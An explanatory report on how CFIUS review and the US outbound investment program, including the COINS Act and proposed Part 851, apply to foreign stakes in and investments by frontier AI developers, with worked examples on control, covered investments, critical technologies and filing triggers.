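# CFIUS review and US outbound investment rules as means of control over frontier AI developers

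## What the two investment programs are and what they were built to do

The United States government screens investment across its borders through two programs, both led by the Treasury Department. In the older one, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investment in American businesses for risks to national security. The newer one, the Outbound Investment Security Program, bans some American investments in Chinese firms that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology, and requires investors to report some others to the Treasury.

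Both programs can cover deals involving frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The programs regulate investments, and what the investor and the company provide each other, rather than AI development itself.

### Four things a government might want to control

President Biden gave one reason to care about such companies in *Executive Order 14105* (2023), which started the outbound program. He tied progress in AI and advanced computing to more sophisticated weapons and to code-breaking. He was writing about foreign countries, but American companies build similar systems, and a government that fears these capabilities abroad has a motive to ask who holds them at home. "Control" over a developer can mean at least four things.

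*Ownership* is about who can steer the company by voting shares, appointing directors or replacing the chief executive. *Capital* is about who funds it. Ownership and capital often go together, but a foreign state fund can invest billions in shares without votes, and the company may still hesitate to offend an investor it needs for the next funding round. *Access* is about which foreigners get hold of the technology, meaning a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system), the training code and the unpublished methods. A board observer, employee, customer or thief might get access without owning a share. *Conduct* is about how the company trains, tests and releases its models, including what it does when a test goes badly.

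The two investment programs grew out of worries about ownership, capital and access. They have only a limited effect on how a developer behaves, mainly through conditions that officials can attach to a foreign deal. A developer that is wholly owned by American citizens, financed by American pension funds and closed to foreign access would raise none of those worries, yet it could still release a model that helps strangers write malware. A careful developer with excellent testing could also have a hostile state as its controlling shareholder.

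### How CFIUS got its powers

President Ford created CFIUS on 7 May 1975 through an executive order, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (White House, 1975). Oil money was part of the background. The contents list of a government *Foreign Investment in the United States Policy Review*, now in Ford's presidential library, includes a section on the "financial accumulations" of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Ford's order made six officials, chaired by the Treasury's representative, responsible for monitoring foreign investment and reviewing any that might have major implications for "national interests". They could commission analyses and send recommendations upward, but they could not stop a deal.

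In 1988, Congress gave the President the power to suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover through the Exon-Florio amendment, which put the review process into Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service brief *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) traces the change largely to alarm over Japanese firms buying American companies with defense business. Much of the process was optional. In the version preserved in the U.S. Code (2006), the President or a designee "may" investigate a deal that could bring an American business under foreign control, with 30 days to open an investigation and 45 more to finish it.

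Congress rewrote the law again amid concern over a proposal by a company based in the United Arab Emirates to buy the commercial operations of six US ports. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 gave the committee itself a basis in statute. The general policy still favored foreign investment. *Executive Order 11858*, issued in 1975 and amended by President Bush in 2008, commits the United States to support such investment "unequivocally", so long as that is consistent with protecting national security. Review is an exception to this policy, and officials need a security reason to depart from it.

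Before the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), CFIUS generally could not review foreign investments that stopped short of control. FIRRMA, which took effect on 13 August 2018 according to the Treasury's archived page *CFIUS Laws and Guidance*, extended review to some minority investments in "TID US businesses", those that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some purchases of land near ports and military sites. It also made filing compulsory for certain deals, where it had previously been voluntary. The minority-investment provision probably mattered most for AI developers, since outside investors in a young technology company usually buy a stake rather than the whole company.

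### Who sits on CFIUS, and what they judge

The committee now has nine members. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the others are the Secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence take part without a vote, and five White House offices observe. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or agricultural businesses.

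Both programs apply to transactions. Under the current text of Section 721, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, CFIUS reviews a "covered transaction", meaning a deal within its legal power, to determine "the effects of the transaction on the national security of the United States". A company comes under CFIUS when a foreign person does a certain kind of deal with it, not because it is large, powerful or dangerous, so a developer with no foreign investors could in principle never be reviewed.

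In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS describes its review as "solely" a matter of a deal's effects on national security, so lost jobs or higher prices are not grounds for objecting to a purchase. Congress told officials to read "national security" as including homeland security and critical infrastructure, and listed factors for them to weigh, such as American technological leadership in areas that affect security. This leaves CFIUS considerable room to consider concerns about AI. It is more tightly limited by the requirement that the effect come from the transaction. If a developer's way of testing its models was already hazardous before the foreign investment, and the investment did not affect it, it is hard to argue that the deal caused the hazard.

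CFIUS formally reviewed 347 filings in 2025, of which 207 were full notices and 140 were shorter declarations, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026) by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Presidents have banned very few deals. The Congressional Research Service listed nine bans up to May 2025, two of which were never enforced. Three of the nine concerned semiconductor companies and none concerned an AI developer. Kirkland & Ellis reports two orders since then, one over the video-systems company Jupiter Systems and one, in January 2026, over semiconductor assets of EMCORE.

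### The outbound program and its dates

During the FIRRMA debate, some members of Congress also wanted provisions to regulate American investment abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), lawmakers and the executive branch diluted or dropped these provisions after pressure from business, among other considerations, and Congress tightened export controls instead.

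President Biden returned to the idea of restricting outbound investment on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a President restrict economic dealings after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The order named three sectors (semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI) and one country of concern, China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It left the details to the Treasury, which published the regulations, 31 CFR Part 850, on 15 November 2024. They took effect on 2 January 2025.

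Those rules sort investments into two tiers. American investors may not make investments in the upper tier and must notify the Treasury of those in the lower. The government does not approve deals beforehand, and investors must work out which tier applies, usually with lawyers. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months. That is a small number compared with the CFIUS caseload, but it does not show how many deals the rules prevented, because an investor who abandons a banned deal files nothing.

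The outbound investment program originally rested on an executive order, which a president could revoke. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, gave the program its own statute. The act added high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered. It also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, but China remains the one that matters for AI investment. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the longer list will have much practical effect, because American sanctions already cover the added countries.

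The Act expires after seven years, on 18 December 2032, unless Congress renews it. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue regulations. Rules issued that day would have about five years and nine months before the Act expires.

The Treasury issued its proposal, a new Part 851, on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. *No Quantum Of Solace* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the proposal's terminology follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in certain documents. The new label does not imply a more capable system. The proposal would replace the graded treatment of AI investments with something close to a flat ban.

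The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes Part 851 as replacing Part 850, while its *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) describes the two as existing side by side. Both descriptions are consistent with the Treasury Department's summary, which explains that the proposal would add dates to the regulations so that Part 851 would apply to new deals and Part 850 would continue to apply to old ones. Until a final rule takes effect, investors have to comply only with Part 850.

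### The same worry from two directions

If a foreign fund buys a tenth of an American AI developer and gets a board observer seat, CFIUS is concerned with what the fund could learn or influence from that position. For minority stakes, Section 721 lists three kinds of access or influence: access to non-public technical information, a seat on the board or as an observer, and involvement in decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive data.

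The outbound program exists to keep certain foreign firms from receiving the money and other help that come with American investment. If an American venture capital firm buys a tenth of an AI start-up in Shanghai, for example, the start-up gets cash along with "intangible benefits" that may be harder to find elsewhere. The 2023 White House order that uses this term lists standing and prominence, managerial help, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing.

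One program addresses what a foreign investor gains inside an American firm, and the other addresses what a foreign firm gains from an American investor. The money flows in opposite directions, but the fear in both cases is that an advantage will pass from the United States to a foreign party. When the Treasury published its proposal, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can (Wiseman and Tang 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

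The two programs mirror each other only partly. CFIUS also has to consider what a foreign owner might do with control of a company, for instance to domestic production that the military relies on, and the outbound rules have no equivalent. The procedures differ even more. CFIUS reviews deals one at a time and can look at investors from almost any country, whereas the outbound program works by category and covers only named countries. Some members of Congress proposed a case-by-case outbound review, known as "reverse CFIUS", but the COINS Act kept the two tiers. The outbound program also places its duties on the American investor, so an American AI developer has to think about it only when the developer itself is investing, say by entering a joint venture with a Chinese company.

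Since the COINS Act, both programs have been part of the Defense Production Act, CFIUS in Section 721 and the outbound program in the new Title VIII. This can mislead, because the Defense Production Act is better known for different powers, which let a President make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers'. HSF Kramer's description of the CFIUS legislation as "parked" in the Act is about right. FEMA's *Defense Production Act 2018* (2020) lists Section 721 under the heading "Authority to Review Certain Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers", and a President who wanted to order an AI developer to produce something for national defense would need authority from another part of the Act.

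## Deciding whether CFIUS can review a foreign stake in an AI developer

CFIUS can review only covered transactions, which Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines. The investor must be foreign and the target must be a US business. If the investor could gain control, CFIUS can review the deal whatever the target does. If it could not, the target must be a TID US business and the investor must also get certain access or influence beyond its shares. CFIUS may therefore be able to review one foreign fund's 0.3% stake in a developer but not another's 9% stake.

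### Who is foreign, and what is a US business

The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the rule that put most of FIRRMA into effect, defines a foreign person as a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. A foreign national is anyone who is not a US national, including permanent residents who have not become citizens. A Delaware start-up controlled by a founder with a green card is therefore both a foreign person and a US business.

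A company registered abroad is a foreign entity only if its principal place of business is outside the United States or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges. Even then, it is not a foreign entity if it can show that Americans ultimately own most of its equity. In one of the rule's examples, a company is registered and run abroad, unrelated foreign investors hold 45% of it, and Americans hold the rest. That company is not foreign, but it would be a foreign person if one of the foreign investors controlled it. CFIUS's reach therefore includes a Delaware fund that a foreign state controls but may not include a Cayman Islands fund with mostly American owners.

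Whether the target is a US business is rarely in doubt. Under *31 C.F.R. § 800.252*, a US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever controls it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all qualify. So does the San Francisco office of a foreign developer, so CFIUS may be able to review the American part of a sale between two foreign companies.

### Control without a majority

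*§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. It sets no minimum ownership percentage. The important matters include selling the company's main assets, closing or moving its research facilities, approving its operating budget, choosing new lines of business, appointing or dismissing senior managers, and setting policy on non-public technical information.

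The examples in the regulation show that a foreign investor's rights can matter more than its percentage of the votes. A foreign private equity fund with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. A foreign company with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But a foreign company with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its other rights are only standard protections for minority shareholders. These protections include a veto over selling substantially all the company's assets and a right to buy more shares to avoid dilution.

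Investors in large private funding rounds often negotiate vetoes, so the wording of each one matters. A foreign fund that could veto an AI developer's annual budget could in effect decide whether the company trains its next model, because computing is one of the largest items in that budget. CFIUS would probably regard this as control even if the fund held only 1% of the company.

Several foreign investors can also control a company together. For example, five investors who each hold 10% of the votes control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a block, but not if they act separately. CFIUS also considers whether the investors belong to the same foreign government, which matters when two or three state funds from one country join the same funding round. During the 2019 consultation, some commenters told the Treasury Department that the threshold for control was so low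 that it discouraged investment. The Treasury kept the threshold, noting that Congress had not directed it to narrow the definition of control.

### What a smaller investor has to receive

Most foreign stakes in the largest developers are far too small, and carry too few rights, to give control, so CFIUS can review them only as "covered investments". Under the regulations, as republished in CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, the target must be a TID US business and the investor must get one of the three things Section 721 lists for minority stakes: a board or observer's seat, material nonpublic technical information, or involvement in certain substantive decisions. A right to nominate a director counts as a seat. The investor must also be "unaffiliated", meaning that it does not already hold more than half the votes directly or have the right to appoint more than half the board (FindLaw, *§ 31.800.250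 Unaffiliated TID U.S. business*).

There is no minimum stake for a covered investment either. The Treasury's examples include one of 4%, and the definition would give the same result for a stake of 0.4%.

"Involvement" includes giving input into a final decision, advising the person who makes it, and sitting on a committee with power to decide. Having the right to be involved is enough, even if the investor never uses it. Voting its shares does not count, so an ordinary shareholder's vote on a merger does not turn a small stake into a covered investment.

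"Material nonpublic technical information" means non-public know-how about the design, location or operation of listed infrastructure, or non-public information that is necessary to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology. It does not include financial results or a bare notice that the company has finished a prototype, as in a Treasury example where the investor held 5%. If an AI developer's models are not critical technologies, its secret methods for training them fall outside the definition, however valuable they are, and a foreign investor could receive them without making its investment reviewable on that ground.

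A board observer's seat makes an investment in a TID US business reviewable without that link. If a developer is a TID US business only because it holds personal data, the seat is enough even if the board never discusses the data.

A foreign investor can also gain these rights after it invests. If it buys 10% of a TID US business with no special rights, and the company later lets it appoint a director, that change is a covered transaction. Investors and companies therefore have to repeat the test whenever they amend a shareholder agreement, as well as when shares are transferred.

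### Whether an AI developer makes a critical technology

Any one of technology, infrastructure or personal data can make a company a TID US business. A company that designs, tests or develops a critical technology qualifies even if it does not manufacture that technology.

The technology test depends on export law. The eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* covers military items, certain nuclear items, and dangerous biological agents and toxins. Two other entries matter for AI developers. One covers items on the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology, if Commerce controls them under multilateral agreements or for reasons such as regional stability. The other covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. CFIUS therefore relies on decisions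 that Commerce and other departments made for a different purpose, rather than deciding for itself which AI systems are critical technologies.

Until 2025, no entry on the Commerce list covered the weights of large language models as such. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, then added entry 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The entry was for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. The leading developers have very probably trained models beyond the 10^26 threshold.

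The bureau said it controlled weights rather than code because model designs and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train. The rule required a license to export the weights to any user in any country, with exceptions. Commerce gave regional stability as a reason for the control, which is one of the reasons that count under the CFIUS definition of critical technology. A developer with a large enough closed model therefore had a critical technology from 13 January 2025, when the rule took effect.

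Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it did not amend the regulations at the time. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce was not enforcing it, and the bureau planned to rescind it formally by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

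For deals signed after the announcement, models above the threshold seem to remain critical technologies until a formal rescission takes effect. The CFIUS definition depends on whether an item is on the list and for what reason, and an announcement does not take an entry off the list. One could argue that Commerce does not "control" an item in any real sense once it has told exporters to ignore the entry, but the literal reading of the definition seems stronger. Anyone assessing a deal therefore needs to find the text of the list as it stood on the relevant date.

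Commerce can also control a model without listing it. In June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of two Anthropic models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relies partly on the provision of section 1758 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies. The CFIUS definition of critical technologies refers to the same section. If the letter validly controls the two models, they seem to meet that definition, at least while the letter applies.

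That conclusion is an inference from the two texts, and there are good arguments against it. Under Section 1758, officials are normally expected to identify technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment, whereas the letter binds one company. The letter's other legal ground is the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which concerns who might receive a model and would not make the model a critical technology. Mayer Brown also describes as novel Commerce's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code. By the end of June a customer had sued to overturn the letter. A cautious investor would assume that the named models might count as critical technologies, but the letter does not settle whether any other company's models do.

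A developer may also meet the technology test through something other than its models. Commerce controls certain advanced AI chips for regional stability reasons, so a company that designs such chips for its own data centers would be designing a critical technology. Commerce also controls some encryption software. A lawyer checking a developer's status therefore has to review everything the company builds, including internal tools it never sells.

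### Whether chatbot logs are sensitive personal data

For a company with a popular chatbot, the data test may be the easiest to meet. Under section 800.241, the data must identify individuals and fall into a listed category, and the company must meet a condition based on its scale or type of customer. Companies usually meet that condition by having held or collected such data on more than one million people at some point in the previous twelve months. A company can also qualify if it has a demonstrated aim of reaching that number and the data are an integral part of its main products. The million-person minimum does not apply if the company tailors products to US agencies with intelligence, national security or homeland security responsibilities, as some AI developers now do. Genetic test results fall under a separate rule that also has no minimum.

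The category that looks most relevant to chatbot conversations, non-public electronic communications, covers messages between users of a service if a primary purpose of the service is to let people communicate with each other. A person typing to a model is not writing to another user, so most chatbot logs probably fall outside the category, even if they are private. A service with group chats might come closer.

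The category for data on a person's physical, mental or psychological health condition is a better fit, because people ask chatbots about symptoms, medication and depression. If 1% of a service's 100 million annual users mention a health condition in conversations linked to their accounts, the service reaches one million people in this category. The other categories include data that could reveal financial distress, location data from phones, and biometric templates. FindLaw reproduces an example in which a credit agency qualifies because it maintains consumer reports on more than one million people, including US citizens.

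Anonymized logs still count as identifiable data if a party to the deal can reverse the anonymization, and encrypted logs count if the business holding them can decrypt them. A developer that reads its logs to investigate misuse, or trains on them, could hardly claim that it cannot decrypt them. Information about a company's own employees is mostly excluded.

A mass-market chatbot provider is very likely a TID US business because of its users' data, even if none of its models is a critical technology. The status of a developer that sells only to businesses is less certain, because it depends on what data the customers send and what the developer retains. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but released no product may hold almost no sensitive personal data.

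### Whether data centers are listed infrastructure

For a non-controlling investment, CFIUS can treat an asset as critical infrastructure only if it is listed in an appendix to Part 800 and the company performs a function that the appendix pairs with it, such as owning or operating it. The list includes major internet networks, undersea cable systems and some energy facilities. Its data center entry covers only data centers located together with an undersea cable's landing point or station.

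An ordinary AI training center does not meet this description, even if it uses as much electricity as a city. Owning a large power plant connected to the grid could still make a developer a TID US business, because a separate entry covers owning or operating part of the bulk-power system.

The appendix does not limit CFIUS's review of a deal that could give a foreign person control. The general definition of critical infrastructure covers physical or virtual systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security. CFIUS could consider an AI data center under that definition, but only once the investor's potential control had made the deal reviewable.

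### Investors and deals outside the test

CFIUS's 10% exception keeps a deal out of the *control* category if the investor holds 10% or less of the votes "solely for the purpose of passive investment." The investor must not intend to exercise control or have any purpose other than passive investment. The exception does not exempt covered investments, so it does not protect an investor who holds 4% of a TID US business and has an observer's seat.

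Foreign money often reaches AI companies through American venture funds. The eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* can keep a foreign limited partner's indirect stake in a developer from being a covered investment, even if the partner sits on the fund's advisory board. A limited partner supplies money but does not run the fund. A general partner or equivalent that is not a foreign person must manage the fund exclusively. The foreign partner and the advisory board must not control investment decisions, and the foreign partner must not be able to hire, dismiss or set the pay of the general partner on its own. It must also receive no technical information and none of the other rights that would make a direct investment reviewable. A foreign state could meet these conditions while supplying a large share of the fund's money.

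CFIUS also exempts some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the "excepted foreign states". For an entity to qualify, at least 75% of its directors and at least 75% of its board observers must be nationals of the United States or of excepted states, and dual nationals of other foreign countries do not count. Every foreign holder of 10% or more must also come from an excepted state. A London investment company that was 15% owned by a Saudi state fund would fail this condition, even if British investors owned the rest.

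An excepted investor can take a board seat in a TID US business without making a covered investment. But according to the Treasury Department, CFIUS can still review any transaction that could give a foreign person, including an excepted investor, control of a US business. An investor can also lose its excepted status for a deal if it stops meeting certain conditions within three years of the deal's completion.

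An ordinary loan is not a covered transaction, even when the borrower pledges its shares or assets as security. A loan may be covered if the lender gets rights that normally belong to shareholders or takes over the company after a default. According to the Treasury Department, acquiring a note that converts into shares is not a covered transaction if it brings neither control nor any of the covered-investment rights. CFIUS normally considers the shares' rights when the note converts, though in some circumstances it can consider them when the investor acquires the note.

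A foreign company can also start a new American business instead of buying one. If it leased offices, hired researchers and bought chips, CFIUS would have no acquisition of a US business to review. Once the new laboratory is operating, it is a US business, and CFIUS could review a later sale to another foreign buyer.

Despite these limits, CFIUS can review transactions intended to evade Section 721. If a foreign company gives an American citizen money to buy a developer's shares on its behalf in order to avoid review, the purchase is a covered transaction.

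### When the parties must file

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most covered transactions. Two triggers make it mandatory, and both apply only to TID US businesses. If either trigger is met, the parties must file a short declaration or a full notice at least thirty days before completing the deal.

Under the eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, one trigger applies when a foreign person acquires at least 25% of the votes in the business and a single foreign state, other than an excepted one, holds at least 49% of the votes in that foreign person. The way CFIUS counts indirect holdings can decide whether the state meets the 49% threshold. If a foreign state holds 75% of a parent company that holds 51% of the investor, CFIUS treats the parent's majority holding as 100%, so the state's share of the investor is 75%. If the parent held only 49%, CFIUS would multiply 0.75 by 0.49, and the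 state's share would be 36.75%, which is below the threshold.

For a fund run by a general partner, CFIUS looks at the foreign government's share of the general partner, not its share of the fund. A government could provide 90% of the fund's capital and still not have a substantial interest in it.

The technology trigger for mandatory filing has no minimum stake in the American company. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file when the company makes or develops a critical technology that would need US government authorization for export to the investor, or to someone who holds at least 25% of the votes in the investor. In one example, exporting the technology to the buyer's own country needs no license, but the parties have to file because exporting it to a 25% shareholder's country does.

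Most license exceptions do not change this result, because the parties must disregard them when determining whether an authorization would be required. The rule names a few that do count, including one for encryption. Control deals by excepted investors are exempt from the technology trigger, and certain investments through American-run funds are exempt from both triggers.

Some of the regulation's examples still base the filing requirement on whether the technology serves certain listed industries. The Treasury replaced that industry-code test with one based on export authorizations, as the 2020 rulemaking on GovInfo explains. An investor who relied on an old example could wrongly conclude that it had no duty to file.

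To determine whether filing is mandatory, the parties generally assess whether something is a critical technology as of the date they sign a binding agreement or reach an equivalent earlier step. If Commerce lists a model after signing but before completion, the parties have no new duty to file, but CFIUS may still be able to review the investment.

### A $3 billion stake, worked through

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign state pays $3 billion for shares in an AI developer valued at $900 billion, including the new money. The state is not an excepted foreign state, every share has one vote, and the fund has no other stake in the developer. Its stake is 3 ÷ 900, or about 0.33%. The fund is a foreign person and the developer is a US business, so whether CFIUS can review the investment depends on the rights that come with the shares.

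| What the fund receives | Can CFIUS review the investment? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with no special rights | No | No |
| Shares and a board observer's seat | Yes, if the developer is a TID US business on any ground | Only if the developer makes a critical technology that needs export authorization for this investor |
| Shares and a side letter promising technical reports | Only if the developer is a TID US business and the reports contain material nonpublic technical information | Under the same condition as for the observer's seat, if the investment is reviewable |

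If the fund holds only shares, it has neither control nor any of the rights that make a small stake reviewable. This is true even though the investor is a foreign state, the investment is $3 billion, and the developer may hope for more money from the fund next year.

CFIUS can review the same 0.33% stake if it comes with a board observer seat and the developer is a TID US business. A company with a mass-market chatbot probably is one because of the user data it holds. The observer doesn't need a board vote or access to that data. Filing is voluntary unless the technology trigger applies.

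The side letter is harder to judge because "technical report" could mean several things. Reports that contain only revenue, release dates and a statement that training has finished include no material nonpublic technical information, but reports that describe unpublished methods needed to develop the model might. The model would also have to be a critical technology, so the answer could depend on whether entry 4E091 is still in force. If the developer is a TID business only because of its users' data, even a detailed report on training methods would not make the investment reviewable.

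The government trigger does not apply in any of these cases. Under the same assumptions about valuation and voting shares, a 25% voting stake in the developer would cost $225 billion. In a start-up worth $4 billion, it would cost $1 billion. A state fund that invests $1 billion in the start-up must therefore file because of its state ownership, assuming the start-up is a TID US business, while one that invests $3 billion in the large developer has no such duty. The 25% threshold made sense for identifying investors with real influence over a company, but hardly any state investor will ever reach it at the valuations of the largest AI developers.

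The technology trigger therefore matters most for these companies. If the developer has a closed model that counts as a critical technology and needs a license for export to the investor's country, even a 0.33% stake with a board observer seat requires a filing. Without such a technology, CFIUS may learn of the deal only if the parties choose to file or officials find it themselves.

### Shares bought at or after a stock-market listing

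Part 800 has no general exception for listed shares, but an ordinary purchase of them is not a covered investment because it gives the buyer only a vote and access to published information. CFIUS could review the purchase only if the buyer gained control or got a special right from the company. A separate exception covers a bank that briefly holds shares while underwriting the offering.

A large investor in an initial public offering may sign a separate agreement with the company before trading starts. If a state fund buys $3 billion of shares at the offering price and gets nothing else, the first row of the table applies. If the company also lets the fund nominate a director, CFIUS can review the investment on the same terms as a private one. Existing investors often lose their board rights and access to private information when a company lists, but any rights they keep still need checking.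 Stock splits before a listing do not matter much. CustomsMobile reproduces an example in which a foreign investor with 10% of a company and an observer's seat receives twice as many shares in a split. The extra shares are not a covered investment because the investor's percentage and rights stay the same.

The CFIUS percentages concern votes, and many technology companies go public with two classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes. If founders own 20% of the shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 80%, with one vote each, there are 280 votes for every 100 shares. A foreign state that buys 25% of the company's shares from the public gets 25 of those 280 votes, or about 8.9%. To reach 25% of the votes, it would need to buy 70% of the company's shares, out of the 80% that the public owns.

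The state's $225 billion purchase would then fall below both the 25% threshold for mandatory filing and the 10% threshold for passive holdings. The state would still lose the passive exception if it bought the shares to influence management. If the company was a TID US business and later gave the state a board seat, that change in rights would itself be a covered transaction.

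## What a CFIUS review can find out, require and forbid

If a foreign investment in an AI developer is a covered transaction, CFIUS can question the parties, attach conditions to the deal or refer it to the President, who can block it. CFIUS can learn a good deal about the developer during the review, but its power to impose requirements is narrower, because every condition has to address a risk that the foreign investment creates.

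### From filing to decision

The parties can file either a full notice or a declaration, which is free and generally no longer than five pages. CFIUS has 30 days to answer a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. The last answer is nicknamed the CFIUS "shrug", according to HSF Kramer. After a shrug, the parties can usually complete the deal, but CFIUS can still review it later.

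CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025. It cleared 92, asked for notices in 36 cases, and in 11 said it could not conclude action on the declaration alone. The parties withdrew the remaining one. Kirkland & Ellis calculates that the clearance rate fell from 78% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. A declaration probably suits a simple deal with an investor from an allied country better than a foreign state fund's investment in an AI developer. CFIUS may well ask for a notice in the latter case, and the parties would then have lost a month.

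Section 721, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, caps the fee for filing a notice at 1% of the deal's value or $300,000 (adjusted for inflation), whichever is less. For a $3 billion investment, the cap is about 0.01% of the deal's value.

| Stage | Time limit | Usual results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a notice, a review that CFIUS opens itself, or no conclusion |
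| Review of a notice | 45 days | Clearance, with or without conditions, or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the President |
| President's decision | 15 days | A public decision to block the deal or let it proceed |

A notice can therefore take up to 120 days from acceptance to the President's decision. If the deal could give a foreign government control, CFIUS must investigate unless the Treasury and the lead agency on the case jointly find that the deal would not impair national security. The 0.33% stake in the earlier example would not trigger that rule, even with an observer's seat, because it does not give control.

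CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices filed in 2025. Parties that need more time usually withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the review period. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the other seven, either CFIUS could not find conditions that would remove the risk or the parties rejected the conditions it offered.

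The year's 347 filings therefore covered fewer than 347 deals. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that the 207 notices represent about 170 deals, after subtracting the 37 that parties refiled within the year. The difference between notices and deals is largest for China. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than those of any other country, but Kirkland & Ellis infers that these covered no more than about 15 separate deals.

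### What officials can learn about a developer

CFIUS can require the parties to include partnership agreements and other side agreements with their notice, so it could ask for a side letter like the one in the earlier example. The chief executive or a designee must certify that the filing is accurate and complete, and federal criminal law on false statements applies to it. CFIUS can reject a notice if the parties do not answer its follow-up questions, and under Part 800 it can issue subpoenas.

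In 2025, the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, whose scientists, engineers and data specialists work on CFIUS cases. Kirkland & Ellis expects them to ask what a technology can do, how easily someone could transfer it, and what a foreign investor would learn from access to it. They could also ask an AI developer who can copy its model weights, how it divides research among teams, and which government agencies use its models.

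The Director of National Intelligence separately analyzes the threat and must normally deliver the analysis within 30 days of CFIUS accepting the notice. The Director must report what the agencies know and identify gaps in the intelligence, which could help when an investment fund's ultimate backers are hard to trace.

CFIUS must keep confidential almost everything the parties submit, including the fact that they filed. This material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. CFIUS can give information to Congress, use it in legal proceedings, and share it with other US agencies or allied governments when national security requires. If CFIUS discovered that a developer protected its model weights badly, it could alert another security agency but could not publish the finding to warn customers. The public usually learns of a case from the parties or from a presidential decision, which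 the President has to announce.

### How CFIUS analyzes the risk

According to its page on risk, CFIUS must assess three elements before it suspends a deal, imposes conditions on it or refers it to the President. *Threat* is the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. *Vulnerability* is how far the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm. *Consequences* are the effects on national security that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

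For the state fund with a board observer, officials would assess the threat by asking whether the fund's government wants advanced AI methods and could use the observer to get them. The vulnerability would depend on what the board discusses and how well the developer separates board papers from research. The consequences would depend on how much a rival laboratory could gain from the information. The same seat might be harmless if the fund came from a close ally or if the board never saw technical material.

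In Executive Order 14083 of September 2022, President Biden told CFIUS to consider a deal's effects on supply chains and technological leadership, and named AI among the technologies that matter for both. The order also covers cybersecurity, sensitive data and investment trends across an industry. That last factor lets officials consider whether a small stake is one of several that investors from the same country are buying in AI companies. The order, published on GovInfo, does not change which deals CFIUS can review.

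On 29 July 2026, the Treasury published a matrix of the eight kinds of risk that CFIUS most often finds. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026) lists them as critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data security, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. Technology transfer is the obvious concern for an AI developer, but supply assurance could also matter if the military relies on the developer's models. The matrix describes that risk as a foreign investor limiting products or services that the government needs for critical national security missions.

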